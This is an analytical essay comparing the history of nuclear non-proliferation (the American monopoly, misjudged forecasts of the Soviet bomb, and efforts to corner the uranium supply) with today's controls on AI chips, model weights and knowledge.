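# Nuclear Non-Proliferation History as an Analogy for Controlling AI

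## The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI: background

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy often turn to its history for help with the similar problem of deciding who should have access to the chips, finished models and know-how behind the most capable AI systems. From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A later treaty regime kept the number of nuclear-armed states low. People now cite both the failure and the success as evidence in arguments about AI.

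The comparison has reached governments, and people use it to argue both for winning a race to advanced AI and for restraining one. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China called for a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first nuclear bombs. The US energy secretary spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The heads of some AI companies have asked for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites.

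### What a bomb needs and what an AI model needs

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction is called fissile material, and obtaining it is the hard part of building a bomb. Uranium ore is the starting point, but less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. A state can raise that share in an enrichment plant, today usually with centrifuges, or it can run uranium through a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. Both routes require industrial-scale facilities. The state also needs a working design and a means of delivery, such as an aircraft or a missile.

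Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, stress that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists rarely cross a border unnoticed. They also see a hard line between civil and military programmes, since a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. The line is a little less sharp than that, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, which is one reason inspectors watch such plants.

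A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run huge amounts of text, code and other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the right one, and adjust the weights slightly, over and over. Training requires many specialised chips, methods (the model's design and training recipe), and staff who can put them to use. Running a single copy of the finished model also requires chips, but far fewer than training does.

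These inputs can partly substitute for one another. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power at roughly sixteen times China's, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six months. The article attributes this in part to inventive methods, able researchers and American help. A bomb programme has less room for such substitution because better design cannot replace fissile material.

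Bombs and AI models differ more than the inputs used to make them. Every additional bomb needs its own fissile material, while anyone who holds a model's weights can copy the file at almost no cost. Klyman and Piliero point out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Users can also cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own data. Private firms also build most AI models. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

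### Four things that AI access controls restrict

AI access controls are limits on who may obtain AI chips, model weights or technical knowledge, or use a finished model. These four need separate treatment because their nuclear counterparts differ, and one has hardly any counterpart.

Chip controls limit who may buy computing hardware. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). The closest nuclear parallel is control over uranium and enrichment equipment.

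Weight controls keep thieves from getting a finished model's file, or keep its developer from publishing it. They can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone may download its weights. Stealing weights is more like stealing a finished bomb than a blueprint, except that the owner still has the original and the thief can make more copies.

Knowledge controls cover unpublished research, trade secrets and the people who know them. Wartime secrecy about bomb design is the obvious parallel.

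Use controls restrict who may send requests to a model, and for what purposes, while the model stays on the developer's own computers. Gibbons reports that Anthropic, a leading AI company, at first limited access to its model Claude Mythos 5 so that trusted parties could fix weaknesses in their software. Nuclear states guard their bombs closely and do not sell the public any use of them, so nuclear history offers little guidance on use controls.

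In practice the four overlap. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A control on shipping hardware has become partly a control on renting it. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to copy the answers and reasoning of a larger one, blurs another boundary. The US government accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, and China's government calls the accusations unfounded. If the technique works well enough, a customer who only has permission to use a model can obtain much of what the controls on chips and weights were meant to protect.

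### From fission to the non-proliferation treaty

The main events in the nuclear story are these:

- 1938: Chemists in Berlin discover nuclear fission.
- August 1939: Albert Einstein signs a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warns President Roosevelt that uranium research could lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and that Germany might be building them.
- 16 July 1945: The United States tests the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert.
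- 6 and 9 August 1945: The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- 1946: The United States presents the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It would give an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan fails.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- 1968: The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opens for signature.

The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, almost nineteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. "The nuclear precedent" can therefore mean either a short American monopoly with no agreed rules or a long period in which the two strongest rivals both had the bomb and wanted to stop others from getting it. Lessons from one period may not apply to the other.

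### How the argument from nuclear history runs

An argument from analogy starts with known similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between horizontal relations, which are the similarities between the two cases, and vertical relations, which are the connections within one case, especially causal ones. This distinction helps in judging such arguments. In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, and he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too had inhabitants. The similarities were real, but he had no reason to think that a moon or a daily rotation makes a planet fit for life.

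Arguments about AI access usually take this form:

1. Some feature of nuclear technology made a control work, or made it fail.
2. AI shares that feature, or lacks it.
3. So a similar control on AI will work, or will fail.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only when its members control something that nobody else can get without them. The commentary argues that plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition but that AI has no equivalent input, so a regime based on the nuclear model will not hold AI back.

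Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Klyman and Piliero treat advanced chips as the one part of AI that governments can control, because the chips are a finite physical input that few countries can make. AI Frontiers replies, in effect, that smugglers already move chips and that the current suppliers will not dominate forever. Evidence about the chip trade can do much to settle this dispute.

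The first step gets less attention than it deserves, and it must establish different things depending on the conclusion. Someone who argues that an AI control will work must show that the shared feature is enough for success, given whatever else the two cases have in common. To argue that the control will fail, they must show that the missing feature is indispensable, because its absence from AI proves little if something else could do the same job. AI Frontiers does claim that the feature is indispensable. The claim is persuasive for a control meant to shut rivals out entirely, but much less so for one meant to slow a rival down, where partial control of an input might be enough. The commentary itself accepts that export controls provide a window of time.

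Comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI can mislead when they rely on a feature that did not cause the nuclear outcome, and the origin of the 1968 treaty is an example. Klyman and Piliero call nuclear governance a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hope that AI policy will not need a similar catastrophe. But the horror was freshest in 1946, when the Baruch Plan failed, which is a reason to doubt the pessimistic inference that an AI treaty will come only after a comparable disaster. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports another explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, who argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting further spread. If that is right, an AI disaster would not by itself bring a treaty, and a treaty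 could still come without one. Hiroshima may still have been necessary, since there is no way to test whether the treaty would have happened without it.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, surveyed the lessons scholars have drawn from nuclear history for AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that combine nuclear terms with AI. She then read titles, abstracts and introductions and followed up reference lists. She included works that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain and whose main purpose was to give insight into AI risks or governance. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations, or only propose applying existing law to particular AI applications. This left 43 works.

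She sorts them by the problem they address. One group studies the early development and governance of a transformative technology, mostly by looking at the 1940s, when scientists tried secrecy and statesmen considered giving up the bomb. Another deals with international security and strategy. Writers in this group tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, since AI has so many uses other than weapons. A large group covers international institutions and agreements. Its favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is also often criticised. The last group, which is relatively new, covers domestic safety regulation and borrows from the rules for nuclear power plants: liability law, incident reporting, and the requirement that operators show their activities to be safe. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion by LaRoche and Panda (2026), goes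 further and treats governing AI domestically as the harder and more urgent task.

Many critics reject the analogy because the technologies differ so much. Hatz answers that scholars use it in three ways that do not require close similarity.

The nuclear comparison provides concepts for thinking about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states refrain from racing to build superhuman AI because rivals could sabotage the attempt. The comparison also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan's lesson that a rival will not accept a scheme that locks in the other side's lead. Finally, it broadens the range of policies people consider. Governments once seriously discussed handing the most dangerous technology of their day to an international body,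 so a proposal for an international monopoly over computing power can at least be taken seriously.

Hatz is right that the objects in an analogy can differ widely, and the psychology of analogy supports this. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Chips therefore need not resemble uranium, but the relations must match. For instance, both must have few suppliers and no substitute that a buyer could soon find. Whether the relations match is a separate question, and it becomes pressing as soon as someone wants to base a forecast on the analogy.

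Nuclear concepts can help describe AI policies, but they cannot predict the results on their own. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) uses the Cold War idea of confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other) to classify the AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026. The term distinguishes the dialogue from arms control, since the dialogue has no enforcement or verification, but it doesn't establish whether the dialogue will reduce tensions. Similarly, applying the nuclear concept of deterrence to sabotage raises the question of whether each side could detect and disrupt the other's AI project in time, but answering it requires facts about data centres and spying.

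The nuclear precedent can help people imagine international control of AI, but it is poor evidence that such control would work, because international control of atomic energy was open to discussion and still failed.

Hatz's defence is weakest for warnings, because a warning is already a prediction. The claim that secrets will leak from AI laboratories because they leaked from the Manhattan Project is a prediction, and so is the claim that an agency on the atomic model would not suit AI. Hatz holds that in such cases the differences generate the insight, but a difference is informative only if it bears on why the original control succeeded or failed. Her own review contains a counter-example. Many authors conclude that nuclear-style inspection cannot work for AI because software is intangible. Baker, in a 2023 study of arms control, accepts the difficulty but argues that inspectors could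 manage it by concentrating on chips, which are tangible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two meanings of "plausible": worth investigating, and probable to some degree. Hatz's three uses reliably establish plausibility in the first sense. Her sample provides little evidence for the second, because she chose the 43 works for drawing lessons from nuclear history, and drawing a lesson does not test whether it holds. She also repeats two cautions from the works she reviews, that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that it offers only a single case. The second caution applies more to some parts of the record than to others. Many states had to decide whether to build a bomb under the treaty regime, so a historian can compare those that did with those that did not. The American monopoly happened once, against one main rival, and every feature that might explain the outcome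 was present at the same time.

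## The American nuclear monopoly and how long it was expected to last

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted a little over four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. The United States kept its lead after both countries had the bomb. Burr (2009), who edits declassified nuclear documents at the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity only in 1953.

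Usable power is the ability to make other countries act, or refrain from acting, because one has the weapon. It also depends on how many bombs and bombers the holder has (the United States had few in the early years) and on whether anyone believes it would use them. People who want a country to reach advanced AI first for the advantages of sole possession are counting on usable power, so it matters how much of it the United States got from its four-year nuclear monopoly.

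### What the United States gained from sole possession

James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, expected the bomb to help him negotiate peace treaties with the other Allied foreign ministers in London in September 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Byrnes wanted "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket", according to the US Energy Department's history. Stimson warned President Truman that negotiating this way would increase Soviet distrust. At one tense moment in London, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked Byrnes whether he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket". The conference ended with little progress, and Byrnes went home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

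*The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) quotes at length from the telegrams between Stalin and Molotov, which show the Soviet side. The Americans and British refused to discuss treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until those countries had broader governments. Stalin told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania, and added a day later that the Soviets should not fear a conference that ended without decisions. On 27 September he called for "complete adamancy". Pechatnov concludes that Stalin saw extra toughness as the best way to devalue the American "atomic ace".

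That conclusion is partly an inference, since the instructions Pechatnov quotes from the conference are about Romania, Japan and who could take part in the treaty talks. But it fits what happened. If it is right, the monopoly made the Soviet Union harder to bargain with, because any concession would have shown that the implied threat worked. The Americans didn't yield either, turning down Soviet requests for a trusteeship in western Libya and a share in the control of Japan. The bomb may have made them less willing to compromise, but they could have refused these requests without it.

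Some historians think the bomb gave the United States more leverage. Gar Alperovitz, whose work Gill reviews in *Cold War Origins*, argued that it made American diplomacy firmer in 1945 and the Soviets more willing to give way. Gill dates the end of the Soviet concessions to the London conference, so even on this account the gain lasted only weeks. The Soviets may also have wanted to preserve the alliance, which would have led them to make some concessions even without the bomb. Pechatnov shows that Stalin and Molotov went into the conference hoping for the sort of agreement they had reached during the war, and that they accepted an invitation for Marshal Zhukov to visit the United States partly to avoid offending Truman.

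Iran looks at first like a better example of the bomb giving the United States leverage. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past a deadline of 2 March 1946, and on 24 March Moscow announced that they would leave within six weeks. In 1952 Truman claimed credit for the withdrawal. *Did Truman threaten a nuclear strike if the Soviet Union didn't withdraw* (2018) quotes him telling reporters, "I had to send an ultimatum to the head of the Soviet Union". He misdated this to 1945, and the White House issued a clarification the day he spoke.

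Nobody has found the ultimatum. The essay *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis* (2010) reports that the State Department's historians looked for documents and found none. George Kennan, who ran the US embassy in Moscow until April or May 1946, could not recall a note and did not see how Truman could have sent one. The essay also argues that Truman could not have sent it before 24 March, the day of the Soviet announcement.

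Stalin also had something to gain from leaving Iran. On 4 April the Soviet Union and Iran reached an agreement, and Moscow expected an oil concession that the Iranian parliament would have to ratify. That autumn, in *1946 10 01 Dekanozov telegram to Stalin*, Dekanozov (1946) was still demanding that Soviet officials get the agreement carried out. The parliament never approved the concession. Stalin may have had the bomb in mind when he withdrew, but the record contains no atomic threat that he could have been responding to.

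In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, and the Western powers supplied the city by air until the blockade ended in May 1949. The American monopoly did not prevent the blockade, but it may have limited it, because Stalin had good reason not to shoot down transport aircraft and risk a war in which only the other side had atomic bombs. However, he had good reason to avoid war even without the monopoly, and the success of the airlift is enough to explain why he ended the blockade.

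CIA analysts at the time consistently judged that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), a study by a CIA staff historian, holds that later research has shown they were right. If Stalin had no plan to attack, the fact that he didn't is poor evidence that the bomb deterred him, though the bomb may have been one of the reasons he had no plan.

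Stalin's behaviour after the monopoly ended is better evidence that it had restrained him. Burr argues that having a bomb emboldened Stalin to support Kim Il-Sung's plan to invade South Korea, and quotes Evgueni Bajanov's judgement that Stalin "was now more confident of the Communist bloc's strength". But the Communist victory in the Chinese civil war, in the same autumn that the monopoly ended, also strengthened the bloc, and the two effects are hard to separate. Still, the monopoly seems to have done more to discourage new Soviet ventures than to win concessions on matters Stalin already cared about.

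A country can benefit from AI in ways other than threatening rivals. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts the bomb, whose effect was immediate and visible to all, with general technologies such as electricity, which took decades to spread through economies. It cites Jeffrey Ding's argument that a state's capacity to absorb such a technology often matters more than inventing it. The essay also allows that AI could have an immediate effect, if a system could disable an enemy's cyber defences and command systems all at once. Byrnes's experience is a reason to doubt that a rival would give way just because such a system exists, but it is little guide to what a country could gain by using better AI in its own laboratories and factories.

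### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

What the United States should do with its nuclear monopoly depended partly on how long it would last. In October 1945, after the London conference, Byrnes wanted to put off talks on international control. State Department minutes record that he felt closest to the views of General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Groves told the Senate the next month that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Delaying talks carried little risk if he was right, but a great deal if the Soviets needed only five years.

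Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collected the forecasts. In the table, "late" means that the forecaster expected the monopoly to last longer than it did.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Implied date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 5 years with a major effort, 7 to 10 at a normal peacetime pace | 1950, or 1952 to 1955 | 1 year late, or 3 to 6 years late |
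| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years late |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy, more likely 20 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | December 1947 | 21 months early |
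| Vandenberg | April 1946 | Probably no more than 5 years | By April 1951 | None, if read as a limit |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least 4 years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 to 1970 | 3 to 21 years late |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably | Mid-1950, mid-1953 | 10 months late, 46 months late |

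Some of these entries depend on how one reads the forecast. The notes of Groves's September meeting give three years for the science and five for the industrial problems. The total of eight years is more than the low end of his range for a relaxed peacetime programme, so he probably meant the two periods to overlap. Vandenberg's second forecast was about how long the "secret" would last, which is not quite the same as when the Soviet Union would test a bomb.

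J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", but he gave no number of years. In 1954 he called this prediction a bad guess.

### How the CIA got it wrong

On 20 September 1948, the CIA's earliest date for a Soviet atomic bomb was about 21 months away, and its most probable date was about 57 months away. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 11 months later. Someone planning around the probable date would have expected the remaining American monopoly to last five times as long as it did, and someone planning around the earliest date would have expected it to last nearly twice as long.

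After the Soviet test, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the forecast had been off by only "a few months", counting from the earliest possible date. The committee's chairman read out the most probable date, mid-1953, which Senator Eugene Millikin called a "very bad mis-estimate". Using the earliest date did little to defend the forecast, because even a careful forecaster can miss a most probable date by years, but an event should almost never come before its earliest possible date.

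Steury writes that the agency's estimates became more precise but less accurate as the test approached. In October 1946, analysts expected a bomb to reach the production stage between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they thought it "almost certain" that the Soviets could not have one before 1951. By July 1948, they were giving two dates, mid-1950 and mid-1953, and they repeated both on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

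In the July 1948 version of *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Hillenkoetter (1948) told Truman that his analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project what little they knew into the future. Steury thinks this was a poor template because the Soviets had German specialists, published American material and stolen secrets, and already knew that a bomb could work.

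The analysts also believed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and they kept believing it despite contrary evidence. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported shipments of very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was sending 30 tons a month, while the United States made only three to five tons a year. Shipping papers showed that some of it went to a Soviet uranium works. The analysts calculated that this much calcium could be enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but in June 1947 they decided that known Soviet ore reserves could not support a programme of that size.

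The same report included a worst case, in which the Soviets matched the American pace from then on. It gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit", which was about four months after the actual test and closer than any later estimate.

Good intelligence about one part of the Soviet programme could also mislead. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. According to a State Department note on the estimate of 1 July 1949, there was definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but not even low-grade rumours of suitable graphite. With heavy water alone, the Soviets could not have made enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. But Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, had told Stalin in 1946 that they would use graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet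 Heavy Water Project*. The American committee left the earliest date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950, partly because it had not ruled out graphite.

### Gordin's explanation

Gordin notes that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates, which were the least accurate. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been and, unlike most outsiders, knew that the United States and its partners controlled nearly all the uranium then known. But secrecy also kept forecasters from combining the information that different agencies held, and institutional interests influenced estimates where information was missing. The Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, favoured early dates for a Soviet bomb, while the Navy favoured late ones. None of the forecasts in Gordin's collection explicitly allowed for Soviet spying.

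Gordin's second explanation is that forecasters rarely specified what they were predicting. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to build one, running a reactor, producing fuel for weapons, exploding a test device, holding a stockpile, or being able to bomb the United States. Forecasters could therefore agree on "five years" while predicting different things, which made the estimate seem more reliable than it was. The predicted date also kept moving back, because "five years" meant 1950 when people said it in 1945, but they were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

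This fits public debate better than it fits the CIA. Gordin points out that the CIA's estimate of 1953 was five years from 1948, just as its estimate of 1950 was five years from 1945. But Steury's record shows that the agency's range included 1953 from October 1946, and that it was still using that date in August 1949. It kept to a fixed date and failed to revise it when evidence such as the Bitterfeld shipments came in.

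Gordin argues that the obstacles Groves foresaw were real, and that the ruined economy and the uranium shortage slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves failed to allow for Stalin, who could push an impoverished country's resources into one project, strip factories from occupied Europe, and suppress any protest. The physicists came closer to the right date partly by luck, because they had paid less attention to the obstacles that Stalin overcame.

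Groves told the House that the range from 5 to 20 years depended entirely on how "all-out" the effort was, and in September he had given five years for a major effort. Both five-year figures were only about a year too long. He understood roughly how long a crash programme would take, but he misjudged which kind of programme Stalin would run, and by November he was telling senators to expect something much slower.

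### What "months behind" means in AI

The claim that one country is some months behind another in AI has the specification problem that Gordin describes. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months. That estimate covers only models, not the gap between the two countries in chips, unreleased research, or the ability to run a model for millions of users.

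Suppose an American company finishes a model in October and releases it in January, and a Chinese company releases one that matches it on the same tests in July. The lag between releases is six months. If the Chinese company also released its model as soon as it was ready, the lag between finished models is nine months. If it has enough chips to serve at most a tenth as many customers, it may be years behind in use. Each figure could be correct, and each matters for a different policy. Someone worried about a dangerous skill spreading should care when the second model first has that skill. A general or an economist may care more about how many copies the country can run.

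The first Soviet test came about 49 months after the American one, but the Soviet lag depended on what was measured, and Soviet production in quantity only began in 1953. Claims about a lag in AI are harder to test because the leader keeps moving. Anyone who predicted "five years to a Soviet bomb" year after year had to be wrong eventually, because the target was fixed, whereas "six months behind" can be true every year if both sides advance at the same pace. "Six months behind" also measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. How long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position is a forecast, and the two numbers will differ whenever the pace changes.

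A useful claim about an AI lead therefore has to specify the capability, the test that measures it, and whether it compares finished, released or widely used systems. Even then, some of the facts are private. Gordin notes that today's forecasters face corporate secrecy, while forecasters in the 1940s faced military secrecy. Gordin also notes that nobody can yet say exactly what the milestone is for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work).

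### How the United States found out about the test

Stalin wanted the test kept secret so that the United States would have no extra reason to speed up its own weapons work. The Americans found out anyway because they had spent two years preparing to detect foreign nuclear tests. General Dwight Eisenhower gave the air force that job in September 1947, and an interim network was running routinely by spring 1949, only months before the test.

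On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust. Technicians checked the filters with a large Geiger counter and found traces. This was the detection network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. More planes collected air samples. Britain sent special flights when the air mass was due to pass north of Scotland, and the US Navy examined rainwater from Alaska and Washington, DC. Chemists at Tracerlab, a contractor, and at Los Alamos analysed the debris, while meteorologists traced the winds back to estimate where and when the debris had originated.

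Hillenkoetter sent Truman a cautious report on 9 September. Burr recounts in a later article that it described "an abnormal radio-active contamination" and gave an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis. By 19 September the air force's specialists had concluded that the source was a plutonium bomb exploded between 27 and 30 August. Truman announced the news on 23 September.

Some officials did not immediately recognize that the American monopoly was over. On 20 September, CIA analysts who had little contact with the scientific work produced a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Modern War Institute essay mentions high-level doubters who did not want to believe the monopoly had ended and needed more evidence.

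The filters collected debris from the last step of the Soviet programme, the bomb test. From that debris, the CIA's *ESTIMATE OF STATUS OF ATOMIC WARFARE IN THE USSR* inferred that the Soviets must have had a plutonium-producing reactor in operation since about October 1948. If so, the reactor had been running for most of a year while the agency still estimated that the bomb was years away. The detection system worked, but it raised the alarm too late to prevent a Soviet bomb.

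### Whether an AI threshold would leave a trace

The Modern War Institute essay argues that AI will have no equivalent of those filters. It says neither the United States nor China is likely to know when the other has reached superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, or when an AI system has really begun to improve itself repeatedly. People may take a long time to agree that superintelligence exists. The essay cites the surprise over the Chinese company DeepSeek's efficient models as a sign of how badly people can misjudge a rival's progress.

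Superintelligence would be hard to detect for two reasons. First, a laboratory can finish a model and keep it private, without releasing anything like the fallout that drifted across the Pacific after the Soviet test. Second, superintelligence has no clear definition, whereas a nuclear explosion is easy to recognise. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (2006) relates that Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet programme, checked whether the test had worked by telephoning an observer who had seen the American tests of 1946 and asking whether it looked the same. No such comparison is available for superintelligence, so even an inspector with full access to a laboratory could disagree with its staff about whether their system qualified.

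The essay is persuasive about superintelligence as a whole, but less so about narrower thresholds. Testers with access to a model can check whether it can break into a certain kind of computer system without help. Once a company has released a model, rivals can test it too, and learn far more about it than the CIA knew about Kurchatov's reactors. An unreleased model is harder to assess when its developer has reasons to hide it.

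Official statements won't fill that gap. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, Molotov said that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Even after Truman announced the test, the Soviet government would not admit that it had tested a weapon and suggested that it had had the bomb since 1947. Gordin explains that Moscow had reason to claim a bomb early, to discourage an American attack, but also reason to stay quiet once it had one, until it had built up a stockpile. AI companies and governments could easily have the same mixed motives.

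Detecting a capability once it is finished is of limited use to anyone who hopes to stop it. They have to watch the earlier work, which the United States did badly in the 1940s. AI may be easier to watch at this stage in one respect. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant-making programme on nuclear weapons, notes in the magazine Asterisk that outsiders can locate and observe the large clusters of computers that train advanced models, but that it is hard to tell what those computers are being used for. Counting them would help to estimate the most a rival could be doing, much as the Bitterfeld calcium did, but only if analysts were willing to change their minds in response.

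## Controlling a scarce input: uranium and AI chips

American officials tried to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union had, and from 1944 they also tried to buy up the world's supply before anyone else could. Today's controls on AI chips rest on a similar hope that whoever holds one scarce input can decide who gets the technology. The uranium effort slowed the Soviet Union but didn't stop it. Whether chip controls can do better depends largely on how many chips a rival needs and what it can use instead.

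### The Combined Development Trust

The United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust in June 1944 to acquire uranium and thorium, and made General Groves its chairman. Thorium mattered because a reactor can turn it into uranium-233, which can also fuel a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, a large secret intelligence operation called Murray Hill gathered information on deposits around the world, and the Trust then bought as much of the supply as it could. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project passed the money through Groves's personal bank account. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* puts the total he deposited by 1947 at $37.5 million, or about $686 million in 2025 dollars.

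The Belgian Congo mattered most because its ore was the richest in the world. In 1944 the Trust agreed to buy Congolese ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide, according to the US State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*. For later contracts, the mining company wanted a clause tying the price to gold. American law did not allow this, so the Americans paid a 15% premium on their share instead.

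The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that in December 1945 Groves told the American, British and Canadian officials who oversaw the Trust that it was seeking exclusive control of all deposits, wherever they were. It wanted all of Portugal's uranium because the deposits there were big enough for a country to experiment with. In Travancore, a princely state in India, mining of thorium-bearing sands had stopped while the British negotiated. Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years, which would have left nothing for later buyers. The officials approved the policy, at least until a wider international arrangement could replace it.

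### What 97 per cent control meant

Groves had just reported to the committee, based on a world survey, that the Trust countries controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, 1945). Gordin gives the same figure as a share of all known uranium, which makes the Trust's position sound stronger than Groves claimed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the communist who headed French atomic research, was more accurate when he complained of an American monopoly of the world's "marketable" uranium (Time, *Atomic Age Pure Science*).

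The Trust's share was much smaller for ore that nobody was mining yet. Of the large deposits of lower-grade ore that companies could soon develop commercially, the British Empire had 60%, in South Africa, and Sweden had the rest. Of the large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost did not matter, the Trust countries had 35%, and Russia and Argentina had the other 65%.

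Groves admitted that complete control was impossible, but he was confident because he thought the Russian deposits were far inferior and probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". At the committee meeting, someone pointed out that using them would take a "revolution in extraction technique", and Groves added that there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. He was right that the plan would fail if the Soviets disregarded costs, but he didn't expect Stalin to do so.

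The Trust also measured its success by its share of world output, when it needed to know how much uranium was left for a rival. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons, less than a tenth of what the Trust bought in the 1944 Congo contract alone. If the Trust controlled 97% of the supply, the remaining 3% would be enough for a rival once the total supply passed about 3,300 tons. The supply was also likely to grow. Gordin explains that uranium had few uses before the war, chiefly as a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. Most people thought it was rare, but the post-war rush to find it showed that it was reasonably plentiful.

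### Where the Soviet Union found its uranium

Some of the ore was already outside the Trust's control when the Trust began. In 1938 Germany took over the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia, then thought to be Europe's largest uranium deposit, and in 1940 it captured 3,500 tons of Congolese ore in Belgium, according to Big Think. American and Soviet teams searched Germany for the stocks at the end of the war, and each recovered part of them. The Soviet part probably included ore from the Congo, the source the Trust was trying to close off.

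After the war the Soviet Union also got uranium from Czechoslovakia, its zone of Germany, and Central Asia, where it prospected on a large scale. In his letter, Groves considers undiscovered deposits as far away as Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa but mentions neither Czechoslovakia nor Germany. Perhaps he counted them in the remaining 3%, or thought them too small to matter.

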